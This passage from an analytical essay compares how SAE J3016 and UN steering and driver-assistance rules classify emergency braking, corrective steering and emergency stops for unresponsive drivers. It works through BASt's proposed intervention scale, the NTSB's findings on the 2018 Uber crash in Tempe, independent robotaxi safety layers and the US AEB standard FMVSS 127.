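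A manufacturer still can't attach any label it likes. SAE accepts that someone might say a feature isn't Level 4 because it sometimes needs a remote human to perform the fallback. By the same reasoning, a system designed to continuously steer the car along the middle of the lane isn't lane keeping assistance, even if the manufacturer calls it that. Tests can count against a declared level, though they can't conclusively establish one.

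Outsiders who have the car but not the design documents, such as a consumer testing organisation or an academic studying crashes, can measure a dead band of 30 cm but can't tell from it which classification is right. Two cars that behave identically could have different classifications, both correct, and a manufacturer could in principle change a borderline system's level by rewriting the manual. An outsider comparing crash rates for "Level 1" and "Level 0" cars would then partly be comparing what manufacturers had written. This is tolerable in a voluntary vocabulary but more serious when legal duties depend on the classification.

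### Corrective and continuous steering in UN rules

UN vehicle regulations set requirements for approving vehicles, and countries that apply a regulation recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) covers steering equipment. It separates corrective steering from what it calls automatically commanded steering, which it divides into categories. The most relevant definitions are:

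| Function | What it does | Wording on time |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective steering | Counters a sudden side force, improves stability or corrects a lane departure | "for a limited duration" |
| Category A | Helps with parking or low-speed manoeuvring on demand, at up to 10 km/h | None |
| Category B1 | Helps the driver keep the car in its lane | None |
| Category B2 | Keeps the car in its lane without further commands, once the driver has activated it | "for extended periods" |
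| Category C | Performs a single sideways manoeuvre, such as a lane change, on the driver's command | None |

Unlike J3016, these definitions refer to elapsed time, but they don't give a number of seconds for "limited" or "extended". Time also can't separate corrective steering from category B1, because the B1 definition doesn't mention time. The United Nations counts an automatically commanded function as active even if it steers discontinuously or is only ready to steer. The system making 22 corrections could meet that description. It counts as corrective because its purpose is to correct a lane departure, so the regulation relies on purpose, much as SAE does.

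Regulation 79 defines parking steering as an automatically commanded function that works on demand, although it may last only seconds. This supports the view that short manoeuvres count because the driver has handed over a task.

Regulation 79 and J3016 use similar names for different kinds of steering. The introduction to Regulation 79 gives "Lane Keeping" as an example of automatically commanded steering, which keeps a car on an ideal path, and "Lane Departure Avoidance" as an example of corrective steering. SAE's "lane keeping assistance" is therefore corrective steering in the UN's terms, despite its name.

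The United Nations has amended Regulation 79 many times since 2018, but none of the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments*, a list on a website that tracks vehicle rules, mentions a change to the boundary between corrective and automatically commanded steering. They describe changes to warnings, test tolerances and lane-change procedures, among other things. The UN's vehicle forum adopted a further series of amendments in March 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, these amendments deal mainly with approving vehicles that have automated driving systems, and also let a driver slow down a remote parking manoeuvre.

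The 2018 text had no rules for approving category B2 systems, which keep a car in its lane for extended periods without further input. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) filled much of this gap. It covers systems that help a driver control both steering and speed "on a sustained basis", and its introduction equates them with SAE's Level 2. While such a system controls only one of the two, it is at Level 1.

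A steering function already approved under Regulation 79 stays outside Regulation 171, even if the car also controls its own speed at the same time, unless the manufacturer declares the function part of a driver control assistance system. Two cars could therefore do much the same thing under different rules. This matters because Regulation 171 requires the car to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, eyes are on the road, or both.

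Regulators have since tried to tie more requirements to what a system does. In June 2025 a UN working party considered a British proposal to make any vehicle with category B2 functionality comply with the appropriate version of Regulation 171, as GlobalAutoRegs records. The proposal also covered category E functions, which decide on manoeuvres and complete them without asking the driver. Germany, the Netherlands and the UK had proposed an earlier version because the first amendments to Regulation 171 added safety requirements for hands-free driving and for manoeuvres that the system starts, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025).

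Corrective lane keeping now has its own regulation. The UN forum adopted rules for emergency lane keeping systems by 37 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Emergency Lane Keeping Systems (ELKS)* (2025). EVKX's *Emergency Lane Keeping*, a page on a car website, identifies the rules as Regulation 178 and gives February 2026 as the date they enter into force. The page describes emergency lane keeping as an intervention against a particular risk and says drivers should never rely on it for routine steering.

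An approval authority is better placed than an outside assessor to judge borderline systems. UN Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to submit documents on the system's design, and combines an audit of them with track tests, road tests and monitoring after sale. Some requirements are hard to verify by watching a system perform, so the regulation words them as "the system shall be designed to". The authority can check these by examining the control strategy. On the long bend, that would show whether the engineers had written the software to steer the car or to step in when the driver stopped steering.

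## A German proposal for a separate scale, tested on the unresponsive driver

Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), whose earlier levels SAE largely adopted, agrees that AEB doesn't belong on the scale of driving automation. Its researchers object that AEB then has no classification at all. They made the case in 2017, when Gasser, Frey and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Definitions for Automated Driving and ADAS*, argued that functions with such an effect on road safety deserve more visibility. (ADAS are advanced driver assistance systems.)

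Suppose one car has no emergency functions, while another can brake for an obstacle and stop itself if its driver passes out. A buyer or an insurer can't use J3016 to tell them apart, even though AEB alone roughly halves front-to-rear crashes in the American data.

People had tried to solve this by putting emergency functions in the driving levels, usually at Level 1. Gasser and colleagues reject that as inconsistent, because the levels describe continuous automation and an emergency brake doesn't operate continuously. They accept SAE's exclusion and propose a second scale alongside the first.

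SAE could fairly answer that J3016 isn't a safety rating. The German scheme isn't one either, since it would give a car with a poor emergency brake the same label as a car with a good one. The scheme names different kinds of intervention, and regulators need those names before they can write separate rules for each kind.

### Three principles of operation

The scheme starts with how a function affects the car's motion, which BASt calls its principle of operation:

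- **A, informing and warning.** The function affects the car's motion only if the driver acts on it. Examples are traffic sign displays, drowsiness alerts and collision warnings.
- **B, continuous automation.** The function does at least part of the driving continuously. SAE's Levels 1 to 5 all belong here.
- **C, temporary intervention.** The function takes direct control for a limited time in a situation that could lead to an accident.

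Gasser and colleagues classify single functions rather than the packages that carmakers sell. A typical AEB package sounds a warning, which is an A function, and then brakes, which is a C function.

The scheme covers only what the engineer E. Donges calls vehicle guidance, which means choosing a path and a speed in traffic and steering and braking accordingly. It leaves out navigation and also stabilisation, the fine corrections that keep a car on its intended path. It therefore excludes electronic stability control, although SAE names that alongside AEB as an example of an active safety system. The researchers say they could extend the scheme to cover it.

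### The grid for temporary interventions

BASt divides C functions by the kind of hazard and by how much control the function takes. In an abstract hazard, the driver is doing something unexpected or nothing at all, but no collision is imminent. In a concrete hazard, a collision is imminent and the driver usually can't react in time.

| Degree of intervention | Abstract hazard (I) | Concrete hazard (II) |
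|---|---|---|
| α: supports or corrects the driver | Corrective steering when the car leaves its lane; speed assistance that slows a speeding car to the limit | Brake assist, which adds force after the driver brakes; evasive steering assist |
| β: acts in the driver's place, within limits | Emergency assist, which slows and steers the car when the driver does nothing | AEB; automatic evasive steering |
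| γ: takes complete control | Full control until the car reaches a safe state | Full control to deal with the imminent collision, including a managed return to the driver |

The grid separates functions that share a name in everyday language. For example, NHTSA uses AEB for both crash imminent braking, which is βII because it replaces the driver's action, and dynamic brake support, which is αII because it works only if the driver brakes first.

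The grid also shows how one intervention can lead to another. After an AEB stop (βII), the driver has to take over immediately. A γII function would manage that handover, and if the driver didn't respond, it would switch to the kind of control used for an absent driver (βI or γI).

The boundary with continuous automation is less clear. The lane keeping system that made 22 corrections on one bend fits αI, but Gasser and colleagues don't say after how many corrections or seconds an intervention stops being temporary. Speed assistance raises the same problem. If a driver keeps the accelerator pressed for 10 km, the function may hold the car at the limit the whole way, much as cruise control would. The German scheme gives these functions a label, but whether they are B or C still depends on what their makers intended.

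### Overriding a driver and overriding a machine

Gasser and colleagues use the term "primary controller" for the person or continuous automation system that is driving when a C function intervenes. In both cases, they describe the intervention as an independent machine action that temporarily overlays the primary controller's action. Because the scheme treats human and machine controllers alike, it is worth trying on AI agents, where the controller is usually a machine.

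UN Regulation 171, for example, requires cars with a Level 2 system to have emergency braking too, according to the 2024 text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. While active, the Level 2 system may not suppress that braking. If the system fails to slow for a stationary lorry, the emergency brake can override it just as it would override an inattentive driver.

Steering works differently, because a Level 2 system may suppress emergency steering functions if the rules for those functions allow it. The same function might therefore correct a human driver but stay off while a machine is steering, so the overlay doesn't always work the same way in practice.

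What happens after emergency braking can also differ. If it stops the car while a Level 2 system is controlling the speed, Regulation 171 does not let the system resume speed control without input from the driver.

The German proposal barely covers whether a machine controller may override the intervention. Under the proposal, drivers should be able to override C functions with a significant action, though they will seldom have time. A machine controller would have time. If it could cancel emergency braking whenever its own assessment differed, the brake would give no protection against obstacles the controller had failed to recognise. The overlay is equivalent for the car's motion, but designers still have to decide which of the driver, the controller and the emergency brake can override the others.

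### A driver stops responding

Emergency assist tests SAE's argument about the driver's role harder than AEB does, because there may be no driver able to take the car back. Suppose a driver is using a Level 2 system on a motorway at 100 km/h and loses consciousness. Both hands slip off the wheel and the driver's head drops. The text on EUR-Lex sets these latest times, counted from that moment:

- At 5 seconds, the car asks the driver to hold the wheel and look at the road.
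- At 8 seconds, it makes the request to look at the road more intense, with sound or vibration.
- At 13 seconds, it tells the driver to resume unassisted control immediately.
- At 15 seconds, it escalates the request to hold the wheel.
- At 18 seconds, it begins its response to an unavailable driver, which must bring the car to a safe stop.

The car covers 500 metres in those 18 seconds if it keeps its speed. If it then slows at 2 m/s², an assumed rate for a gentle stop, it needs:

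- time to stop = v/a = 27.8/2 ≈ 14 s
- distance to stop = v²/2a = 27.8²/4 ≈ 193 m

The system therefore drives for about 32 seconds and 700 metres after the driver loses consciousness. A real system may act sooner, because the regulation lets it skip warning stages.

It may also take longer to detect an unresponsive driver. If the driver's eyes still point at the road, the first request can come up to 10 seconds after their hands slip off the wheel, its escalation up to 20 seconds after and the stop up to 30 seconds after. If the hands stay on the wheel as well, neither timer starts. The manufacturer must then have some way to check on a driver who has given no input for a prolonged period, but the regulation doesn't specify how long that is.

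These timers measure behaviour but don't diagnose its cause. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement*, a draft protocol from the European car-safety testing programme, distinguishes a microsleep of up to several seconds from longer sleep, and both from a driver who becomes unresponsive, probably through sudden illness or extreme fatigue. A warning may wake a driver from a microsleep and have no effect on an unresponsive one, so the car has to try the warnings before it can distinguish the two.

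UN rules call the function that stops the car a Risk Mitigation Function. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Description of Risk Mitigation Function (RMF)*, this emergency function steers "for a limited duration" to bring an unresponsive driver's car to a safe stop. If a car's Level 2 system can propose lane changes or start them itself, Regulation 171 also requires the car to be able to change lanes during an emergency stop on a highway. Its maker must design it to move towards a slower or emergency lane where that is possible and safe.

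Gasser and colleagues describe emergency assist at βI as lacking a full view of the traffic and depending on other road users to cooperate. A car that can check the next lane and move into it is partway from βI to γI.

The timings may change, since a UN working party has adopted a draft of further amendments to Regulation 171, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It also isn't obvious when an intervention starts if a car warns, flashes its lights and then brakes. In July 2026, the working party received a proposal to count the intervention from the signal that switches on the hazard lights, which could come no sooner than five seconds after a warning, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

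### Approved as a steering correction

UN regulators initially had no category for these systems. In February 2020, the carmakers' association OICA proposed approving them as a new kind of emergency steering function, for cases such as a driver's health problem, GlobalAutoRegs reports. A year later, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the German expert told the working party that authorities had been approving the versions without lane changes as corrective steering, "which was not really intended like this".

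The German grid classifies corrective steering as αI and emergency assist as βI. The two had shared an approval category, although corrective steering helps a driver stay in lane and emergency assist steers because the driver has stopped doing so. The difference matters for testing because corrective steering can leave the rest of the driving to a person, while emergency assist has to stop the car without one.

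The regulators then had to act quickly. OICA warned that a newer version of Regulation 79, the UN's steering rules, would prevent further approvals of such systems, with a key deadline in September 2021. The UN forum's voting members adopted the new provisions in June 2021 by 7 votes to none, with 27 abstentions. The episode is good practical evidence for BASt's complaint about missing categories, although J3016 did not cause the gap, which was in the UN rules.

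### Is the driver's role unchanged?

SAE's claim that a momentary intervention leaves the driver's role unchanged holds for AEB, because the driver should still be steering and should take over once the braking ends. An emergency assist system has to work when the driver does neither. For the 14 seconds of the stop, its designers expect the car to steer and brake without any help from the driver. Since roles in J3016 depend on design, it is hard to argue that the driver's role hasn't changed.

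SAE can reply that, under J3016, a driver who stops performing a role still has it. The unconscious driver would then have the whole driving task throughout, and the car would be compensating for the driver's failure to perform it. This account is sensible until the car intervenes, but after that it assigns the task to someone the system has already classified as unable to perform it.

The test of sustained operation doesn't solve the problem. During the stop, the car steers along its lane whether or not anything happens around it, and it may have to respond to other traffic. Fourteen seconds of steering and braking can't be too short in principle to count as sustained, since a parking feature that steers for 15 seconds can be Level 1.

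A driver chooses to start the parking feature, whereas emergency assist starts because the driver has stopped responding. If the definition of "sustained" required the driver to have engaged the feature, it would therefore include parking and leave out emergency assist. SAE is right to give emergency assist no driving level, but the better reason is that drivers can't choose to use it in place of their own driving.

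A tired driver who knows that the car will stop safely may keep driving for longer than one who doesn't. Under Regulation 171, if prolonged inattention triggers more than one response to an unavailable driver, the Level 2 system must stay off until the car is next started. This rule limits repeated use, but it can't be used to determine whether the driver was relying on the system the first time.

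### Failure mitigation in J3016

J3016's term for one version of this stop is "failure mitigation strategy". Clause 3.11 defines it as a function that automatically brings a car with an automated driving system (ADS) to a controlled stop in its path. It applies when a Level 3 user has gone a prolonged period without responding to a request to take over, or when a catastrophic failure has disabled the ADS.

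SAE International calls it a vehicle function, "not an ADS function". Clause 8.6 puts it outside the taxonomy because it happens after the ADS has disengaged or stopped working. This reason differs from the one SAE gives for AEB because it depends on which part of the car is acting, not on how long the intervention lasts.

SAE reserves the term for cars that don't need a supervising driver. A note to clause 3.11 says that some Level 2 cars also brake to a stop when the driver gives no sign of supervising. It calls this "similar in function" but doesn't name it. The table compares J3016's treatment of each stop with where the stop would probably fall in the German scheme, which doesn't discuss every case.

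| Why the car stops itself | J3016 | German scheme |
|---|---|---|
| A Level 2 driver stops responding | Similar to failure mitigation, but unnamed | C, at βI or γI |
| A Level 3 user doesn't answer a request to take over | Failure mitigation, outside the taxonomy | C, at βI or γI |
| A Level 4 system has a fault but can still drive to the hard shoulder | Fallback, part of Level 4 | B |
| A catastrophic failure disables a Level 4 system | Failure mitigation, outside the taxonomy | C, probably βI |

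The Level 3 case is the most awkward for J3016. The ADS has disengaged, the user isn't responding and the car is still moving. The vehicle's other systems perform the stop, but they have no level, and SAE doesn't describe degrees of control for them. The German scheme can at least distinguish a car that is braking in its lane with a limited view of traffic from one that has taken full control.

SAE can defend leaving emergency stops for unresponsive drivers out of the levels. A level tells users what they have to do, and an unconscious user can't act on that information. SAE also says that a Level 3 feature that can reach a safe stop without help in some circumstances still isn't Level 4, because Level 4 requires it to do so whenever fallback is needed within its operating conditions. By the same reasoning, an emergency stop that usually works shouldn't raise a car's level.

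But at the top of the German scheme's grid, temporary intervention is hard to distinguish from sustained automation. Gasser and colleagues allow a γI function to continue driving for as long as necessary. They state that its control differs from Level 4 or 5 only in its objective, which is to reach a minimum-risk state, and in the system having information that the driver is unavailable. If a driver passed out in a long tunnel with nowhere safe to stop, a γI function could drive for several minutes. The intervention would be "temporary" because of its trigger and objective, and its duration wouldn't distinguish it from Level 4.

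### From the 2017 paper to the 2026 handbook

Before the 2017 paper, Tom Gasser and André Seeck of BASt had described the three principles with Bryant Walker Smith in a handbook on driver assistance. Gasser and Rico Auerswald of the Fraunhofer Institute for Transportation presented the fuller structure in February 2016, at the end of UR:BAN, a German research project on urban driving. Gasser and colleagues report that a Euro NCAP working group had since accepted it as the basis for sorting its design requirements.

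Shi, Gasser and colleagues (2020) restated the proposal in *The Principles of Operation Framework*, published in an SAE journal. They replaced many uses of "continuous" with SAE's word "sustained", and described emergency braking as intensive but discontinuous automation "of a single task". They repeated their objection about visibility almost word for word and again proposed levels for temporary interventions as a counterpart to the driving levels.

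SAE International accepted part of the proposal. It lists the article among the references in the April 2021 edition of J3016, and in clause 8.13 it uses the three principles to show where the standard fits. But it classifies only B functions and does not adopt the α, β and γ levels for C.

SAE's summary of principle C is also narrower than BASt's. It describes momentary, intermittent action to avoid a crash, with AEB as the example. This fits the concrete-hazard column of the German grid well, but it fits an emergency stop for an unconscious driver less well, since a collision may not be imminent when the stop begins. J3016 has two clauses on failure mitigation, and neither connects it with principle C.

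German researchers have continued to use the principles. *Risikominimaler Zustand* ("minimal-risk state") uses them to organise an assessment of the risks of bringing a vehicle to such a state. The most recent version of the proposal is Shi and Gasser's chapter *Classification of Automated Driving Functions* (2026) in the *Handbook Assisted and Automated Driving*. The German version of the chapter has a section on each principle and another on how they work together and compete. Gasser's chapter on the law in the same German handbook keeps the division between abstract and concrete hazards, so it discusses an emergency stop for an unresponsive driver separately from braking just before a crash.

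## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: emergency braking when a machine is driving

SAE's argument about AEB assumes that a human is driving. When an automated driving system (ADS) is engaged, it performs the whole driving task, which includes braking for a child who runs into the road. Clause 8.12 of J3016 therefore makes crash avoidance part of what an ADS does. In clause 8.13, SAE adds that on a vehicle built to be driven only by an ADS, AEB "is not a standalone feature".

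The rule follows from the definition of "sustained". An automated driving system (ADS) controls the car's speed the whole time, whether it is slowing gently for a queue or braking hard for a child. A 1.7-second emergency stop is therefore part of sustained driving in a robotaxi, even though the same stop would be a momentary intervention in an ordinary car.

J3016 imposes no design requirements, so engineers can add a second system that monitors the ADS and brakes when the ADS fails to. Uber's test cars came from the factory with such a system, but it was off when one of the cars killed a pedestrian.

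### From detection to impact

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 carrying an experimental ADS from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The system had been driving for about 19 minutes, with one operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

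| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the system classified the pedestrian | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle (by radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Unknown object (by lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between the two predictions above |
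| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking withheld |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | – | Operator turned the wheel, which disengaged the system |

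The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, mostly because the system had already planned a right turn at the next junction.

The radar detected the pedestrian about 107 metres away, but the software discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's classification. It assumed that unknown objects stood still and that vehicles and bicycles followed their lane. As the woman walked steadily across the road, the software therefore treated her as a series of new objects, none of which was crossing. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software was not designed to expect pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks.

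### One second without braking

Uber had given the system a special procedure for emergencies:

1. It declared an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³.
2. It then withheld braking for one second, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. It didn't alert the operator at this stage.
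3. If the hazard was still there, it braked up to those limits, provided that this would avoid the collision.
4. If it wouldn't, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It didn't brake hard just to soften the impact.

Uber told investigators that it added the one-second delay because false alarms could cause extreme, unnecessary manoeuvres. The NTSB accepted that a short delay may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but objected to combining it with a design that did not brake when a collision was unavoidable, a situation in which ordinary AEB would brake.

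The limit on how quickly braking could build up also mattered, because at 5 m/s³ a car needs 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the system recognised the emergency. We can roughly calculate what other responses would have achieved from that distance if we ignore the slight braking already under way.

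| Response at 1.2 seconds | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph (63 km/h) |
| Brake at once, within Uber's limits | About 35 mph (56 km/h) |
| The same, but building up at 20 m/s³ | About 23 mph (37 km/h) |
| Full braking of 9 m/s², reached instantly | Stops after 21 metres |

The result in the last row is slightly better than real brakes would achieve, because they take a moment to build up force. Removing the delay alone would have lowered the impact speed by only about 4 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let the system brake to soften an impact, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up to 20 m/s³.

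### The operator as the emergency brake

Uber's main safeguard in an emergency was the operator. Uber instructed operators to watch the road and the system, keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, and take control to avoid a collision. They also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

This reversed the usual arrangement, in which AEB brakes when a human driver fails to. It also left out AEB's early warning, so Uber's operator had to notice the hazard without help and heard the first alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

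The operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking towards where she had put it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash. It identified the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

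Given the conditions of the job, the operator's lapse looks less like an isolated failing. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber had stopped putting a second person in the car about five months before the crash. A safeguard that depends on constant human attention is weakest when the automation usually works, which is also when the operator gets the least practice at stepping in.

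### The Volvo's own brakes

Volvo built the XC90 with City Safety, a collision warning and AEB system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It worked when a person drove the car and switched off automatically when Uber's system took over.

Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for disabling Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one command over the other if both systems sent braking commands at once.

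Volvo later simulated how City Safety would have responded, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. When the simulated driver did not respond, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

These are the manufacturer's figures, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who kept walking in a straight line at a constant speed. The assumption about her walking matters because the simulated car avoided her by slowing enough for her to get out of its way. Video shows her looking towards the car about a second before impact, and a person who hesitated at that moment might not have cleared its path. City Safety's stated speed range for pedestrians ended at 43 mph, roughly the speed of the car.

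Physical tests give some support to the NTSB's conclusion that the factory system might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model, the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In Euro NCAP's tests, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph, which is slower than the car in Tempe was travelling.

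The simulation left out any benefit from warning the operator. If an alert had come 2.5 seconds before impact, the operator could have stopped in time by braking within about 1.3 seconds, at the full braking rate police measured on that road. That would be difficult for someone watching a phone, but possible for someone whose foot was already above the pedal.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with City Safety switched on. It had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system has priority, depending on the circumstances, when both command emergency braking. The companies thus solved both technical problems in about nine months.

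### One controller or two

According to the NTSB, Uber removed a layer of protection without replacing all of its functions. In J3016's terms, Uber's system had taken over the job of avoiding crashes, but in some ways it did that job worse than the equipment it replaced. This doesn't show that SAE's rule is wrong, because a developer could build emergency braking into its driving system and make it work properly.

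Uber simulated the crash with updated driving software from September 2018. The software would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she was crossing, and begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact, early enough to make an emergency stop unnecessary. Uber had already studied this crash, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar hazard. Still, it illustrates how a single system that plans the whole drive can avoid emergencies that a separate brake could only react to, which is the main attraction of using one controller.

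A single controller also avoids conflicting commands. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) when an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead. Braking at 8 m/s² takes 25 metres, so the car would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. Swerving two metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds, or 18 metres, so the car would just miss it. If the ADS starts to swerve and a separate system then brakes hard, the tyres may not have enough grip for both, and the car may hit an obstacle it would have missed. Always following the harder braking command would resolve a conflict between two braking commands, but it would make a collision more likely here.

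Every extra system that can brake also adds its own false alarms. In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two test cars from the robotaxi developer Zoox that had braked unnecessarily hard, one for a cyclist alongside it and the other for a collision its software wrongly predicted. In a 2025 recall filing, Zoox attributed the braking in both cases to its ADS software but did not specify which part. A checker that made one needless emergency stop every 100,000 miles would make 1,000 in 100 million miles.

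An independent checker is useful because it is less likely to miss the same hazards as the ADS. Suppose the ADS misses one hazard in 10,000 and the checker misses one in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same hazard one time in a million. If the checker misses half of the hazards that the ADS misses, because both rely on the same camera or learned from the same data, both fail one time in 20,000. The checker then only halves the risk, however well it detects ordinary hazards.

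In the Tempe crash, Uber's classification software gave wrong information to everything that depended on it. Separate perception would have triggered the warning much earlier but the braking only slightly earlier. Volvo's system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's recognised the emergency. The larger difference was that Volvo's system would have braked hard, while Uber's was programmed not to.

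That still favours an independent emergency brake, because two systems can share a bad policy as well as a bad sensor. Uber's engineers had decided to accept less braking to get fewer false alarms. An emergency brake inside their system would have followed the same policy, while one built by another team with its own rules would not.

### What robotaxi developers say now

Developers of driverless cars now say they keep an independent safety layer, although they build it in different ways. Zoox (2026) has a collision checker that uses its own perception and algorithms to judge whether the main system's planned path is safe, and can intervene if it isn't. Other developers describe something similar, although The Next Web (2026), a technology news site, counted Zoox's veto among the "genuinely unusual" parts of its engineering.

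Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the paths the driving model generates. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer a "hard backstop" and non-negotiable for expanding safely at Level 4. The layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

Waymo's layer is itself based on AI, and the 2026 post doesn't specify whether the layer has its own perception. If it relied on the main system's perception, it could reject a path that would hit a pedestrian only if the main system had detected that pedestrian. Waymo separately describes backup collision avoidance systems that monitor the road ahead and behind and can slow or stop the car if the main system doesn't respond.

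Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) describes the closest equivalent to the factory brake that Uber switched off. Motional, a robotaxi developer backed by Hyundai, runs AEB as an independent layer alongside its main driving system, with dedicated sensing and control hardware.

An emergency braking system that receives the car's planned path can account for an upcoming swerve, so it needn't brake in the middle of the manoeuvre. It also needn't delay braking, as ordinary AEB does, in case a driver is about to act. But it depends on receiving a plan that the car will follow. A system that monitors the road independently still works if the main computer freezes, but it can't take the planned path into account. Waymo's descriptions cover both kinds of system, and using both seems sounder if the developer can keep false alarms down.

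Zoox and Waymo are describing their own products, and neither company says in these accounts how often the extra layer intervenes, how often it is wrong, or how many collisions it has prevented. Waymo also has a commercial reason to emphasize the extra layer. Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single "end-to-end" AI systems introduces risks, because even the best models still hallucinate.

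### The same level with or without the brake

Motional's separate AEB seems to conflict with SAE's statement that AEB is not a standalone feature on a vehicle built for an ADS alone. Motional partly avoids the conflict because its car is a production Hyundai that a person can also drive. Zoox's purpose-built robotaxi is a better test. Its checker examines the main system's plans throughout the drive, so it can easily be seen as one part of the ADS checking another. A brake that has its own sensors and acts only in emergencies looks more like one of the "other vehicle systems" to which J3016 assigns AEB in an ordinary car. BASt's scheme can describe such a brake directly, as an intervention that overlays a machine driver.

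Neither answer affects the level, because J3016's levels depend on how the driving is divided between a human and a machine, and adding a second machine to check the first doesn't change what the human has to do. Uber's system was designed to drive its mapped routes by itself, which makes it a Level 4 design under SAE's rules, even though the test version left the hardest braking to an operator. It was Level 4 both in March 2018, when Volvo's emergency braking was off, and in December, when it was on.

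## Braking standards and crash reporting: what the exclusion means in regulation

A rule that applies only to certain SAE levels can't cover automatic emergency braking (AEB) on its own, because AEB has no level. The U.S. federal standard for AEB avoids this problem by setting requirements for the system directly, without using the levels. The federal order on crash reporting uses the levels to decide which crashes carmakers must report, so it doesn't cover crashes in which AEB was the only system acting.

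### A standard without levels

In November 2021 Congress told the US Department of Transportation to require AEB on new passenger vehicles. NHTSA, part of that department, issued the requirement in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127). It covers cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds when loaded. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives a year.

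Carmakers were already fitting AEB to most cars. Twenty of them had promised in 2016 to make it standard. They met the last part of that promise, for heavier pickups and vans, in 2026, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), an announcement from the insurer-funded research group IIHS. But the promise covered only low-speed braking, and NHTSA decided to regulate partly because most deaths and injuries happen in crashes above 25 mph.

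*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) defines AEB by what the system does and never mentions driving automation levels. NHTSA can run the tests with adaptive cruise control in any setting, so AEB has to work whether a person or a Level 1 feature is controlling the car's speed.

AEB must operate at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h (6 and 90 mph) when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, and up to 73 km/h (45 mph) for pedestrians. The track tests cover a narrower range of speeds, and the car fails if it touches the target.

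| Target | Test speed if the driver doesn't brake | Test speed if the driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Car ahead that starts to brake | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 km/h | Not tested |
| Child crossing from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Not tested |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 km/h | Not tested |
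| Adult walking along the road | 10–65 km/h | Not tested |

NHTSA also runs most of the adult pedestrian tests in the dark.

Above 80 km/h, the standard tests AEB only with a driver who responds to the warning. The test driver presses the pedal about one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g, or 3.9 m/s². Suppose the warning comes 3 seconds before impact at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s):

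- distance left when the driver brakes = 27.8 × 2 ≈ 56 m
- stopping distance with the driver's braking alone = 27.8²/(2 × 3.9) ≈ 99 m
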